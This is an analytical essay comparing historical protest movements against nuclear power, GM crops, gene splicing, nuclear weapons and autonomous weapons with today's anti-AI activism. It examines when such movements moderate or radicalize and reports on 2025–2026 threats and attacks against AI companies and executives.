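French opponents of nuclear power protested as hard as German ones in the 1970s but achieved much less. In *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest*, the political scientist Herbert Kitschelt (1986) tried to explain such differences by comparing four democracies. According to Meyer's (2004) summary in *Protest and Political Opportunities*, Kitschelt compared how easily outsiders could get a hearing for their demands and whether the state could carry out its decisions.

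| Country | Access for outsiders | State's power to carry out policy | Protesters' usual approach | Average reactor delay by 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Open | Strong | Working through parties and officials | 26 months |
| United States | Open | Weak | Working through officials, courts and hearings | 86 months |
| France | Closed | Strong | Confrontation | 16 months |
| West Germany | Closed | Weak | Confrontation | 56 months |

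The delays are for reactors that companies had planned to open between 1976 and 1980. Activists' access to government affected how they protested, and the state's power affected what they achieved. Delays were longest in the two weak states, the United States and West Germany, even though American activists mostly worked through official channels and German ones often did not.

Delay does more damage to a reactor than to most projects, because a utility borrows most of the money before it sells any power. At 10% interest, a debt grows by 61% in five years. Opponents could therefore hurt a project while losing in court. Kitschelt noted in 1986 that no appeals court in the United States or West Germany had ever permanently revoked a reactor's license. (One did two years later, when Germany's highest administrative court struck down the license of the Mülheim-Kärlich reactor, which had barely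 started work.)

Nelkin explains the French case in similar terms. French courts, parties and local governments gave protesters no way to reach the central officials who made nuclear policy. After Three Mile Island, more than 75% of French people polled thought that a similar accident could happen in France and that the government would not tell them the truth about it. Even so, 45% wanted the program to continue and 37% opposed it. France gave up one planned plant, at Plogoff in Brittany, but only after voters elected a new president in 1981.

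Kriesi, in *The Political Opportunity Structure of New Social Movements*, concludes from Kitschelt's scheme that weak states make it easier to block projects than to carry out new policies. Power in these states is spread among courts, regions and agencies, so a movement can often find someone to block a project but struggles to get a new policy carried out. This conclusion fits AI better than the scheme itself does. Anti-AI groups in the United States have similarly stopped many data centers but won few laws that restrict what AI companies do.

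Critics have found several weaknesses in Kitschelt's explanation. Kitschelt classified Germany as a closed country, but Kriesi considers it fairly open because of its federal system and strong courts. This disagreement suggests that experts' knowledge of the outcome may influence how they label a country. Kolb, in *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, argues that studies of four or fewer countries offer more explanations than they have cases to test them on, and that they leave out public opinion and splits among leaders. Kolb compared 18 countries up to 1986 and found that both of these factors mattered, along with political institutions and the movement's goal. Opponents did best where they only had to keep nuclear power from starting, as in Denmark, Ireland and Norway, because it is harder to close an industry that has already invested.

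Some campaigns ended in votes that could easily have gone the other way. In a 1978 referendum, Austrians blocked a finished nuclear plant by about one percentage point. Two years later, by about the same margin, Swedes chose a plan that completed six more reactors over one that would have closed the industry faster. Economics also mattered. Between 1973 and 1979, the European Economic Community cut its forecast of nuclear capacity in 1985 from 160,000 megawatts to 71,000. Protest contributed, but so did the recession after the 1973 oil crisis, which slowed growth in demand for electricity. Slower demand growth had also led American utilities to begin canceling reactors several years before Three Mile Island.

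Piazza and Perretti (2019) found that anti-nuclear protest in the United States rose after a company canceled a reactor, as emboldened activists stayed mobilized. Similarly, Koopmans and Duyvendak found that across countries, movements that blocked or slowed construction also gained more public support. If the same holds for data centers, one county's refusal to allow them may lead more people to oppose them in the next county.

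### What did closing the German reactors cost?

Jarvis and colleagues produced the best-known estimate of the side effects of Germany's nuclear phase-out, which shut ten of the country's seventeen reactors between 2011 and 2017. The economists trained a machine-learning program on hourly data about power plants, electricity demand and fuel prices, then used it to predict what each plant would have produced with the reactors open and with them closed. They found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost power. They put the cost to Germany at about $12 billion a year, over 70% of it from deaths caused by air pollution. The abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) gives 1,100 excess deaths a year, which implies a value of roughly $7.6 million per death. The total therefore depends heavily on the value the economists put on a life.

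The final version, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), lowered the estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, with air pollution still the largest part. The lower end is about a quarter of the first estimate.

Defenders of the phase-out object that wind and solar power replaced the reactors, since German coal plants produced about as much electricity in 2017 as in 2010 and Germany's net electricity exports rose almost tenfold. Steady coal output is consistent with the study's conclusion that it would have fallen if the reactors had stayed open, because the new wind farms would have displaced coal instead of nuclear power. This answer fails if the phase-out itself caused Germany to build the wind farms. Deschenes (2022), one of the study's economists, says in *Out of phase* that the result holds even after counting the faster investment in renewables. Still, a model of power plants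 can't show whether German voters would have paid for so much wind and solar power if they had kept their reactors.

Another objection concerns the risk of an accident. The 2022 paper argues that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate that risk to think the phase-out worth its cost. But more than 150,000 people had to leave their homes after Fukushima, and a densely populated country might reasonably pay more than the average expected loss to rule out such a disaster, as people do when they buy insurance. Still, at least €3 billion a year would be a high premium, especially when the alternative to nuclear power also kills people. Many German campaigners opposed coal too, and could add that the government chose to close reactors before coal plants. It did not set a final date for coal, 2038, until 2020.

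Deschenes points out that a nuclear accident is easy to picture, while nobody can trace a particular death to a particular coal plant. In a 2015 survey, 81% of Germans supported the nuclear phase-out. Support fell once energy became expensive. In April 2023, the month the last reactors closed, a poll for the broadcaster ARD found that 59% thought closing them was wrong.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

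Companies began selling GM seeds widely in 1996. Most of the crops could either survive a particular weedkiller or make their own insecticide, which helped farmers but had no obvious benefit for shoppers. Opponents feared harm to health and wildlife, called the products unnatural "Frankenfoods," and objected to companies such as Monsanto gaining control of the seed supply. American exporters also mixed GM soybeans with ordinary ones, so European shoppers couldn't tell which they were eating.

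The main trigger event was a food scare unrelated to genetic engineering. In March 1996, after years of telling people that beef was safe, the British government announced that "mad cow" disease had probably passed to humans. GM soybeans began reaching European ports that autumn, when few people trusted officials' promises about food. In February 1997, scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, and newspapers ran alarming stories about biology in general. Between 1996 and 1999, the share of people opposed to GM food rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 33% to 51% in Britain and from 51% to 81% in Greece.

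Few of the protests were large, but small groups got into the news by occupying Monsanto's offices in superhero costumes, blocking ships and pulling up crops in test fields. They also had powerful allies for their size, since Green parties were part of several national governments by 1999, including those of France and Germany. Farmers, consumer groups and churches joined in. Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, pressed supermarkets to drop genetically modified ingredients. The British frozen-food chain Iceland did so in March 1998, and the other big British chains had followed by the spring of 1999. Switching cost them little because ordinary soybeans and corn were easy to buy.

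In 1997, Austria and Luxembourg banned a GM corn that the European Union had approved. In June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would block new approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labeling and tracing GM ingredients. Approval needed a large majority of the governments' votes, so five countries and a few abstentions could stop it. The European Commission, the EU's executive, could legally have approved products when governments deadlocked, but for years it chose not to.

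The Commission approved no GM products between October 1998 and May 2004, when it approved a sweet corn, so accounts that end this de facto moratorium in 2002 make it too short. In 2006, a World Trade Organization panel ruled on a complaint by the United States, Canada and Argentina. It found that the moratorium had existed from June 1999 until at least August 2003, when the WTO set up the panel, and that the EU had delayed approvals illegally. It did not rule on whether GM food was safe. By then the EU had its new rules, and GM products never returned to most shelves.

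The campaign did more to keep GM crops out of Europe's fields than out of its food. Field trials of new GM plants in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. In 2018 EU farmers grew about 120,000 hectares of GM corn, nearly all in Spain, while American farmers grew about 75 million hectares of GM crops. But the EU still imports millions of tons of GM soybeans a year for pigs and chickens, and the law doesn't require a GM label on the meat. Strict rules also favor large companies, which can afford years of testing, so the campaign probably strengthened some of the firms it attacked.

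The campaign against genetic engineering also affected poorer countries. Zambia refused American GM corn during a food shortage in 2002, partly for fear of losing exports to Europe. Supporters of Golden Rice, engineered to supply vitamin A, blame the movement for delaying a crop that could prevent blindness and death in children. Opponents of the rice answer that some of the delay was technical, because early versions produced little of the vitamin and yielded poorly.

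The evidence went against the campaigners' health claims. In 2016, a review by the US National Academies of Sciences found no evidence that GM foods on the market were riskier to eat than ordinary ones. The campaigners' stronger arguments did not depend on health. People wanted to know what was in their food, and they questioned whether a few companies should own the seeds. The EU's labeling rules addressed the first concern.

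### The Cambridge review board

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another. Leading researchers worried that this could create a dangerous microbe, so in 1974 they asked colleagues everywhere to hold off on the riskiest experiments. The US government issued safety guidelines in June 1976.

Harvard planned to build a laboratory for moderately risky work in an old building, known for its ant infestation, in a crowded city. Some of its own biologists objected, including Ruth Hubbard and the Nobel laureate George Wald. An article about the plan in a weekly newspaper, the *Boston Phoenix*, not an accident, set off the public fight that June. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, sided with the objectors. He had been feuding with Harvard for years and warned that the scientists might create an incurable disease or even a monster.

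After two packed hearings, the city council in July asked for a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments. It later extended the moratorium while a review board of eight residents worked. The members included a nun who worked at a hospital, a structural engineer and the owner of a heating oil business, and none of them did genetic research. They spent about 100 hours hearing and questioning scientists on both sides. In January 1977 they recommended letting the work go ahead under the federal guidelines plus some local requirements, such as monitoring lab workers' health and setting up a city committee to oversee the labs. In February the council made these recommendations law, the first in the United States on gene splicing.

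The scientists lost some time. In 1978 a Harvard team racing to produce human insulin in bacteria had to take its experiment to a military laboratory in England, though mainly because federal rules required tighter containment than Harvard had. Genentech, a California start-up, produced the insulin first. In the longer run the city's rules seem to have helped, because companies that came to Cambridge knew what they would have to do and that residents had already debated the research. Biogen opened there in the early 1980s, and the city now has one of the densest clusters of biotechnology companies in the world.

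The dispute ended well partly by luck, because the feared microbes never appeared. Federal officials began relaxing their guidelines in 1978. If gene splicing had been as dangerous as Vellucci feared, a city law would not have protected people from a laboratory in the next town. The board succeeded partly because it only had to decide on what terms one university could run one kind of experiment, and it could visit the building.

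### How well do these cases fit AI?

Charlie Harrison's *Efficacy of AI Activism* (October 2023) compares AI with six other technologies that people had protested against. Harrison disclosed having taken part in AI protests. For each case, Harrison examined the motives for developing the technology (profit, military value, scientific interest) and for restraining it, then estimated by how many percentage points protest had raised the chance of the outcome.

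| Outcome | Estimated effect of protest |
|---|---|
| Britain's stronger climate targets, 2019 | 40 to 70 points |
| Cancellation of a Harvard experiment in cooling the planet | 30 to 60 |
| Europe's moratorium on GM crops | 30 to 50 |
| Germany's nuclear phase-out | 10 to 30 |
| First national bans on CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer | 5 to 25 |
| Sweden's decision to give up nuclear weapons | 1 to 15 |

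These judgments are Harrison's alone, based on two to four hours of research per case, except for the GM case, on which Harrison had spent 70 to 80 hours and surveyed six historians. Harrison looked for cases where protest might have mattered, so the table, which omits France's reactors, can't show how often protest matters.

The estimates can still make the argument over blame more precise. If protest raised the chance of the German phase-out by 10 to 30 percentage points, protesters are responsible for about that share of its expected cost, or between €0.3 billion and €2.4 billion a year using the final estimate by Jarvis and colleagues. Their share would be larger if Harrison underrates the decades of organizing that created the Greens.

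For Europe's turn against GM crops, Harrison gives most credit to trigger events, hostile press coverage, a broad coalition and a message about injustice. Campaigners focused on a villain, Monsanto, which they called "Monsatan," more than on probabilities. It also mattered that national governments could act separately, because each ban put pressure on the EU to tighten its common rules. AI differs in several ways. American states can also act separately, but a company facing strict rules in one state can train its model in another. Many people find chatbots useful, whereas GM food offered shoppers little. GM crops also had little military value, unlike AI.

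Two of the comparisons from 2023 are now out of date. Harrison thought AI companies were probably lobbying less than biotechnology companies had, which spent over $140 million in the United States between 1998 and 2003. One pro-AI political fund has since started with more than $100 million. Harrison put OpenAI's value at about $30 billion, and by October 2025 investors valued it at $500 billion. The movement's political position has also improved. No governing party anywhere backed a pause in AI training in 2023, and none does now, but Senator Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence, and the governors of New York and Texas have ordered pauses on data centers.

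### What the winners had

In each case opponents needed to persuade only a few people who could block a project. A handful of European governments could delay a GM crop for the whole EU, and a city council could stop a laboratory. Opponents of data centers have used county boards in the same way. Pause groups have no such body to persuade, because no American official has to approve the training of a model.

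The successful campaigns also had allies in office who could act without waiting for majority support from voters, such as Green ministers and a mayor motivated by a grudge. AI's critics have sympathetic legislators, but few allies who run an agency that could delay a frontier model.

People could also do without the product, or thought they could. European shoppers bought other food. Germans could not individually refuse nuclear electricity, but coal plants and neighboring countries replaced it, and the deaths from coal pollution were hard to see. AI is harder to boycott, because employers and software companies often choose it for other people. Pause campaigners can reply that they would leave today's chatbots running, so users would give up only improvements they have never had. Critics would say that delaying those improvements could do harm that the public overlooks, as the German public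 did, for example if a medicine arrives years late.

The most serious objection to taking hope from these cases is that AI has far richer backers and a military rivalry behind it. Harrison answers that financial and strategic interests don't always win. Germany's utilities had stood to gain about €73 billion from longer reactor lives, yet the government closed the last reactors during an energy crisis caused by Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Sweden gave up a nuclear weapons program it could have completed. But Germany could buy electricity from its neighbors, Sweden had concluded that a few bombs might draw it into a war, and neither country was competing for the lead. The Americans who campaigned for a nuclear weapons freeze in the 1980s faced a rivalry more like today's. They helped push President Reagan toward arms talks but didn't get the freeze.

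The United States has unilaterally given up a technology at least once, when President Nixon ended its biological weapons program in 1969. He did so partly because public anger over chemical weapons had prompted a review, and partly because advisers thought a country with nuclear weapons didn't need biological ones. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly expanded its own program.

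## When do movements moderate?

In June 2000, two years after entering government, the German Greens accepted a deal with the utilities that let each nuclear reactor run for about 32 years in total. Many activists had wanted an immediate shutdown. The next year Jürgen Trittin, the Green environment minister, urged party members not to protest against trains carrying nuclear waste to Gorleben, where the movement had fought a waste plant in 1979. The Greens still opposed nuclear power, but they now wanted to protect the deal they had made.

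### Why organizations grow cautious

In 1911 the sociologist Robert Michels published a study of European socialist parties, above all Germany's Social Democrats, who still had a revolutionary program. A large party can't gather all its members for every decision, so it hires officials. The officials control its newspapers and money and learn how to run it, and the members come to depend on them. The officials would also lose their salaries and positions in a police ban or a failed uprising, so they avoid risks. Michels concluded that a few people end up ruling any organization, however democratic its principles, and called this the "iron law of oligarchy." Three years later the Social Democrats in parliament voted to fund the First World War.

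The sociologists Mayer Zald and Roberta Ash argued in 1966 that the law has many exceptions. They held that an organization can also split, merge, vanish or become more radical, depending on pressures inside and outside it. If a group's money and volunteers come from people who want confrontation, its leaders protect it by staying confrontational. Paid staff can also be bolder than the members. The sociologist J. Craig Jenkins found this in a Protestant ministry to migrant farmworkers, whose staff took up the workers' union struggle while many churchgoers preferred charity.

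Hiring professionals can moderate a movement even if nobody fears for their job. Suzanne Staggenborg's 1988 study of 13 American abortion-rights organizations found that volunteers usually started the groups and invented the tactics. Professional managers then wrote procedures, divided the work and favored lobbying, which fits regular office hours better than street protest does. Organizations run by professionals also lasted longer. *Organizational Dominance and its Consequences* (2012) also links professional staff to survival, but to less innovation in tactics.

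Paid staff don't always crowd out volunteers. *Volunteer Activism and Professionalism in Social Movement Organizations* (Kleidman 1994) compared three American peace campaigns. The Emergency Peace Campaign of 1936 and 1937, which wanted the United States to stay neutral, employed 200 people at its peak. It had almost 1,700 local chapters, but most consisted of one or two activists carrying out the national office's plans. The nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s had about 80 paid staff, most of them in local and state offices, and at least 45,000 active volunteers. The difference was partly because the earlier campaign never planned to mobilize large numbers of people. *Replacing Members with Managers* found that among American peace, women's and human rights groups, organizations without members had not displaced those with members.

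A group that is included in policy discussions has something to lose. In 1960 Senator Thomas Dodd accused SANE, a liberal group campaigning against atomic tests, of harboring communists. SANE's leaders had worked hard to be respectable, and they responded by tightening control over local chapters. According to Kleidman, many volunteers thought the response timid and left.

SANE also shows how a movement can lose supporters after a partial victory. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The treaty greatly reduced the fallout that had frightened parents, and SANE soon shrank to a few paid staff and a handful of chapters. The arms race continued, and the United States carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it. Zald and Ash predicted that groups with specific goals would be more likely to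 disband after a success than groups with broad ones. Victory can also make recruiting harder for groups that survive it, as it did for abortion-rights groups after the Supreme Court's 1973 decision in *Roe v. Wade*, according to *Movement and Countermovement Mobilization in the US Abortion Conflict*. Attacks by abortion opponents later helped bring supporters back.

### Does organizing waste a movement's power?

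Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward made the harshest case against organization in their 1977 book *Poor People's Movements*, which studied the movements of unemployed and factory workers in the 1930s and the civil rights and welfare rights movements after the war. They argued that poor people have little money and few lobbyists, but can disrupt society by striking, rioting or sitting in, and that governments make concessions to restore order. These outbreaks are rare and short, and organizers waste them by signing up members and drafting constitutions instead of spreading the disruption. Officials welcome the new organization because it gives them somebody to negotiate with, then ignore it once the disruption ends.

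Massad's 1980 critique, *Disruption, Organization, and Reform*, disputes the history of one of these concessions, Section 7(a) of a 1933 law, which promised American workers the right to organize. Massad points out that there were very few strikes at the time, so disruption can't easily explain the concession. The major strikes came in 1934, and many of the strikers were demanding the right that the law had already promised, so in this case a reform helped to cause disruption.

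Piven and Cloward could answer that the promise had little effect until the strikes forced the government to enforce it. That is a good reply, but it implies that the two kinds of action work together. Democracy Uprising's *Can Frances Fox Piven’s Theory of Disruptive Power Create the Next Occupy?* notes that social movements can combine long periods of patient building with occasional outbreaks of mass protest. The Montgomery bus boycott of 1955 and 1956, for example, lasted more than a year partly because churches and a carpool committee got people to work.

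Piven and Cloward's warning applies to AI only where there is disruption that could be wasted. PauseAI has never led an unruly mass movement that it could have tamed. The 2023 strikes that stopped film production are closer to what Piven and Cloward had in mind, and unions ended those strikes with contracts.

### The nuclear freeze

Like calls for an AI pause, the nuclear freeze proposal asked rivals to stop together. In 1980 the arms researcher Randall Forsberg called on the United States and the Soviet Union to halt the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons and of the missiles and bombers built to carry them. Supporters argued that each side could already destroy the other, so neither would lose if both stopped. They also thought a complete halt would be easier to verify than a numerical limit, because a single new missile would prove a violation. The Reagan administration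 answered that a freeze would lock in a Soviet lead in some weapons, especially the missiles aimed at Western Europe, and leave Moscow with little reason to accept cuts.

Many Americans already feared nuclear war. In a September 1981 Gallup poll, 70% considered it a real possibility, according to the Arms Control Association's *Freeze!* On June 12, 1982, up to a million people rallied in New York as the United Nations held a special session on disarmament. That year Arizona was the only state to reject the nuclear freeze in a statewide vote. The campaign grew to about 1,800 local chapters, and their clearinghouse, which had started small, attracted money from foundations and large donors.

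Congress took up the demand but weakened it. In May 1983 the House passed a nonbinding freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149, with an amendment that would end the freeze if talks failed to produce arms cuts within a set time. Three weeks later it voted 239 to 186 to release money for the MX, a new nuclear missile that a freeze would have forbidden. The House has 435 seats, so at least 82 members voted for both. The Senate set the resolution aside that autumn.

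Many arms control experts thought an immediate, total freeze was too crude but welcomed the pressure the proposal created for negotiations. With their help, politicians could back the freeze as a general sign of support for arms control. Two senators also offered a substitute, the "build-down," under which each side would retire more old warheads than it added new ones. Reagan adopted it in October 1983. Kleidman, who had been active in the campaign, cites sympathetic critics who argue that its staff in effect handed leadership to politicians and that volunteers then drifted away. Reagan won re-election easily in 1984, and in 1987 the freeze organization merged with SANE.

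A history published by Macmillan argues that the movement's lack of a militant wing encouraged co-optation and discouraged larger concessions. But two days after the New York rally, police arrested more than 1,600 people for blockading the UN missions of countries with nuclear weapons. The freeze campaign kept its distance from these militants, so the history's argument depends on whether they count as part of the movement.

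The freeze never happened, but there is a reasonable case that the campaign changed policy. Meyer credits successive antinuclear campaigns with helping to restrain testing, spending and some weapons. Cortright (2024), in *Peace Movements and Policy*, counts the fight against the MX among the movement's successes. Congress limited the missile to 50 in 1985, half the number Reagan wanted. Cortright ran SANE at the time, so he has a stake in the verdict. Peterson shows that White House advisers struggled to neutralize the movement and proposed presenting Reagan as a peacemaker.

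In *Freeze!*, Maar goes further and argues that the movement helped create the conditions that ended the Cold War. That is harder to establish, because Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985 and Reagan's personal horror of nuclear war could also explain those conditions. The campaign probably made it politically harder for Reagan to refuse talks. Its influence on the 1987 treaty, which eliminated a whole class of missiles, is much less certain, since the campaign had lost most of its strength by then.

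### The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of nongovernmental organizations, began in April 2013 by demanding a ban on fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without meaningful human control. It wanted the ban before any army had such weapons. That November, governments agreed to discuss the subject under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Decisions under the treaty require consensus, so a single government can block them.

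The campaign's tactics were already legal, but it adjusted its demand. By 2019 it was proposing a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons, including those that target people, and regulate others. This brought it closer to governments that wanted rules but not a blanket ban. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for a resolution on autonomous weapons, with Russia among the three against.

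In November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged the convention's members to move toward a binding agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). After five days of talks, the 128 countries agreed early on November 21 to draw up "an international instrument" over the next two years. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reported that some governments had objected to the word "negotiate" and settled for "elaborate." Most countries favored binding rules, but the United States and Russia, which have the technology, were reluctant. The campaign called the outcome "watered-down."

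Headlines described the same agreement as a dead end and as an open path. It goes further than the previous mandate, under which experts worked only on "elements" of an instrument. But an instrument need not be a treaty, and any country can still block the text in two years' time. Armies have begun to use weapons with growing autonomy, so the campaign can no longer act before such weapons exist.

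The campaign could have given up on consensus. Opponents of landmines did, and in 1997 sympathetic governments agreed on a ban outside the convention. Most countries joined it, but the United States, Russia and China did not. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could be strict and could be agreed quickly, and it might make the weapons less acceptable even to countries that refuse to sign, but it would not bind the armies most likely to use them. Staying in the slower forum makes sense only if those armies' governments might eventually accept real limits there, and thirteen years of talks offer little evidence that they will.

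### Which AI groups have moderated?

Outsiders can see four signs that a group is moderating: it asks for less than it once did, hires staff, meets officials, or forbids its members to break the law.

| Group | Narrower demands | Paid staff | Contact with officials | Rule against illegal tactics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists and writers | Little; most asked for payment from the start | Guilds had staff before AI | Yes, most effectively in Britain | Rarely an issue |
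| Unions | Yes, in bargaining | Long established | Yes | Strikes mostly follow labor law |
| Religious critics | No | Churches had staff before AI | Yes, often by letter | Rarely an issue |
| Data center opponents | No; some now seek town-wide bans | Mostly volunteers | Yes, at hearings | Rarely an issue |
| PauseAI and PauseAI US | Not formally | A few | Yes | Yes |
| ControlAI | No | Professional from early on | Yes, its main work | Holds no demonstrations |
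| Stop AI | No | None known | None known | Forbids only violence |

Few of these signs show that a group has changed. ControlAI's founders set it up to lobby, and parents' groups began with lawsuits and testimony, so neither had much to moderate. PauseAI had a rule against breaking the law before Stop AI existed. Its official demand has not changed, though in some campaigns it asks for much less, such as that Google keep its promises on safety testing. The Writers Guild clearly narrowed its demands in 2023, when it gave up on keeping AI out of scriptwriting.

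Michels's mechanism should be strongest in organizations with salaries and buildings to protect. The unions and churches have these, but they never asked for a general halt to AI. PauseAI's leaders have few comfortable jobs to protect, but the group is so short of money that they may feel strong pressure to please any donors they find.

Gamson's two questions, whether opponents accept a group and whether its people gain anything, help assess what compromise has achieved. Screenwriters and actors have both acceptance and gains, since their unions were already recognized and they won pay and consent rules that an arbitrator can enforce. Residents of Caledonia, Wisconsin, benefited without being recognized when Microsoft dropped its site there, an outcome Gamson called preemption. Licensing deals pay some creators but give most of them no say.

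The freeze campaign and the killer robots campaign gained much more acceptance than binding change. Gamson calls acceptance alone "co-optation". The term fits the freeze campaign better, because its leaders let politicians redefine their demand, while the killer robots campaign still publicly rejects what governments offer. Religious critics also risk co-optation when AI companies invite them to roundtables. PauseAI has not yet gained acceptance from the companies it opposes. It has met dozens of legislators, but no legislature has yet voted for a pause.

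## When do movements radicalize, and what does violence do to their cause?

British women had been petitioning Parliament for the vote for almost forty years when Emmeline Pankhurst founded the Women's Social and Political Union in 1903. At first its members heckled ministers and marched. In November 1910, after the prime minister refused to give a suffrage bill more time, police beat women outside Parliament for hours, and more members began breaking windows. From 1912 some of them set fire to empty buildings. Pankhurst forced out two of the Union's leaders who objected to the escalation.

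Researchers link radicalization to harsh policing, rivalry between factions, and officials who ignore lawful requests, all of which the suffragettes faced. Campaigners who believe that time is running out may also take greater risks.

### Which conditions hold for AI?

People have less reason to break the law when lawful methods sometimes work. The African National Congress campaigned peacefully for almost fifty years, then turned to sabotage in 1961, the year after South Africa's government banned it. By contrast, American opponents of data centers can speak at hearings, sue and vote, and in 2026 they won almost every local vote. Pause groups can hold marches and meet legislators, but no legislature has given them what they ask for. This is far less severe than a ban, but it could still make people lose patience.

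Rivalry between groups matters most when a movement is shrinking. The political scientists Donatella della Porta and Sidney Tarrow studied Italian protest between 1966 and 1973 and found that the gravest violence came as mass protest declined. Small groups that could no longer draw crowds competed for the remaining activists by being more militant. Stop AI's founders left PauseAI over whether to break the law, and Stop AI later argued internally over nonviolence. But protests against AI have been growing. If the Italian pattern holds, the risk of violence would be greater after the excitement of September 2026 fades.

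Anti-Tech Resistance, which began in France in 2022, makes one of the most sweeping demands. It wants to bring down the whole technological system and return to pre-industrial tools, and it draws on the writings of Ted Kaczynski, who killed three Americans with homemade bombs between 1978 and 1995. The group operates in the open, and its known actions are blockades, disruptions and conferences. In November 2024 it blocked an AI conference in Rennes. The following February it disrupted a Paris meeting of other AI critics for inviting the city's mayor, who then canceled. French left-wing and environmental groups call it reactionary. So far its demands are far more radical than its tactics, but by recommending Kaczynski's books it may attract people who also admire his methods.

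Police violence can turn protesters into militants. On June 2, 1967, a West Berlin policeman shot and killed Benno Ohnesorg, a student, at a demonstration against the Shah of Iran. A group that later carried out bombings and a kidnapping named itself after the date. Police have treated opponents of AI much more mildly. They have arrested Stop AI members for blocking doors, and *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026) reports scores of arrests of Americans who protested over data centers or defied officials at local meetings. Even so, an arrest at a public hearing can persuade residents that the hearing was a sham.

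Pause groups meet the last condition most clearly, since some of their members expect AI to kill everyone within years. A suffragist who lost a vote in Parliament could try again the next year, but someone who expects a catastrophe by 2029 has only a few attempts. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that expecting advanced AI could cause upheaval before it arrives, because people react to what they believe is coming, just as a sound bank can fail because its customers believe it will. The argument is theoretical, so it gives no basis for estimating how many activists such a belief would move to violence.

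The case for violence is weak even for someone who is sure that AI will soon cause human extinction. Governments would have to agree to a pause in AI development and enforce it, and an attack on an executive would probably make legislators less willing to meet campaigners. The attack would leave the company's staff, computers and models in place. The attacker would also have to be right about the danger, its timing and the effect of the attack, and AI researchers disagree widely even about the danger.

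### Violence and threats since 2025

The first serious alarm about violence came from inside Stop AI. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that co-founder Sam Kirchner allegedly assaulted another of the group's leaders in late 2025, during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. Stop AI expelled Kirchner, and he disappeared within days. Fearing an attack, the group warned OpenAI and the police. Callers told police that Kirchner had threatened to "murder people" at OpenAI's San Francisco offices, and the company told its staff to shelter in place. No attack followed, and Kirchner was still missing in July 2026.

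In early April 2026, someone reportedly fired shots at night into the home of Ron Gibson, a city councilman in Indianapolis, and a note at the door read "no data centers." According to Duffy's *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*, the shooting followed the approval of a data center in Gibson's district. The note doesn't show who wrote it or whether the writer belonged to any group. Opponents of data centers were winning most of their votes that year, but those wins would do little to console someone who had just lost.

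Three days later, at about 4 a.m. on April 10, someone threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman, setting an outside gate on fire. Less than an hour later, a man threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. Nobody was hurt, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) says officers found him with a document that argued for killing AI companies' CEOs and investors and listed names and addresses.

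Federal prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, a legal category that includes firebombs. San Francisco's district attorney added charges of attempted murder and attempted arson, according to Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder in Altman Attack* (2026). He pleaded not guilty on May 5, according to the Associated Press's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026). His lawyer, Diamond Ward, says that the case is a property crime at most and that Moreno-Gama was suffering from acute psychosis. By July 8 a judge had scheduled a preliminary hearing for August 19, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). His diagnosis could qualify him for treatment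 instead of a trial, but the defense was not asking for that at the time.

In September about ten people smashed windows and sprayed graffiti, including the slogan "burn the data centers," at the Montreal building of Mila, Quebec's AI research institute, according to a police spokesperson quoted by Wilkins. Vandals also damaged a nearby AI company's offices. Police questioned a 25-year-old woman and released her without conditions. Journalists wrote in headlines that protesters had "ransacked" the lab, although police described damage to windows and walls. Mila was an odd target, because its founder, Yoshua Bengio, shares the pause groups' fear that AI could cause human extinction.

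Threats are harder to count than attacks. Hindustan Times' *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (2026) reported in July that violent threats against AI companies were rising and turning into real incidents. People have also vandalized robotaxis and delivery robots, though some of them may just be annoyed by robots on the sidewalk and have no view on AI policy.

### Were organized groups involved?

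Moreno-Gama's known links to organized groups are limited. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that he joined its public Discord chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages, but had no role in the group and attended no events. None of the messages explicitly called for violence, but moderators judged one ambiguous and warned him. According to Goldman, a message from December 2025 read, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." After the attack, a moderator began deleting his messages, as PauseAI does when it bans someone, but stopped once the group realized that investigators might need them.

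Stop AI says he joined its online forum, asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting after being told firmly that it would. Duffy reports that, in an exchange with the hosts of a podcast about AI, he also wrote about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs," a reference to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare.

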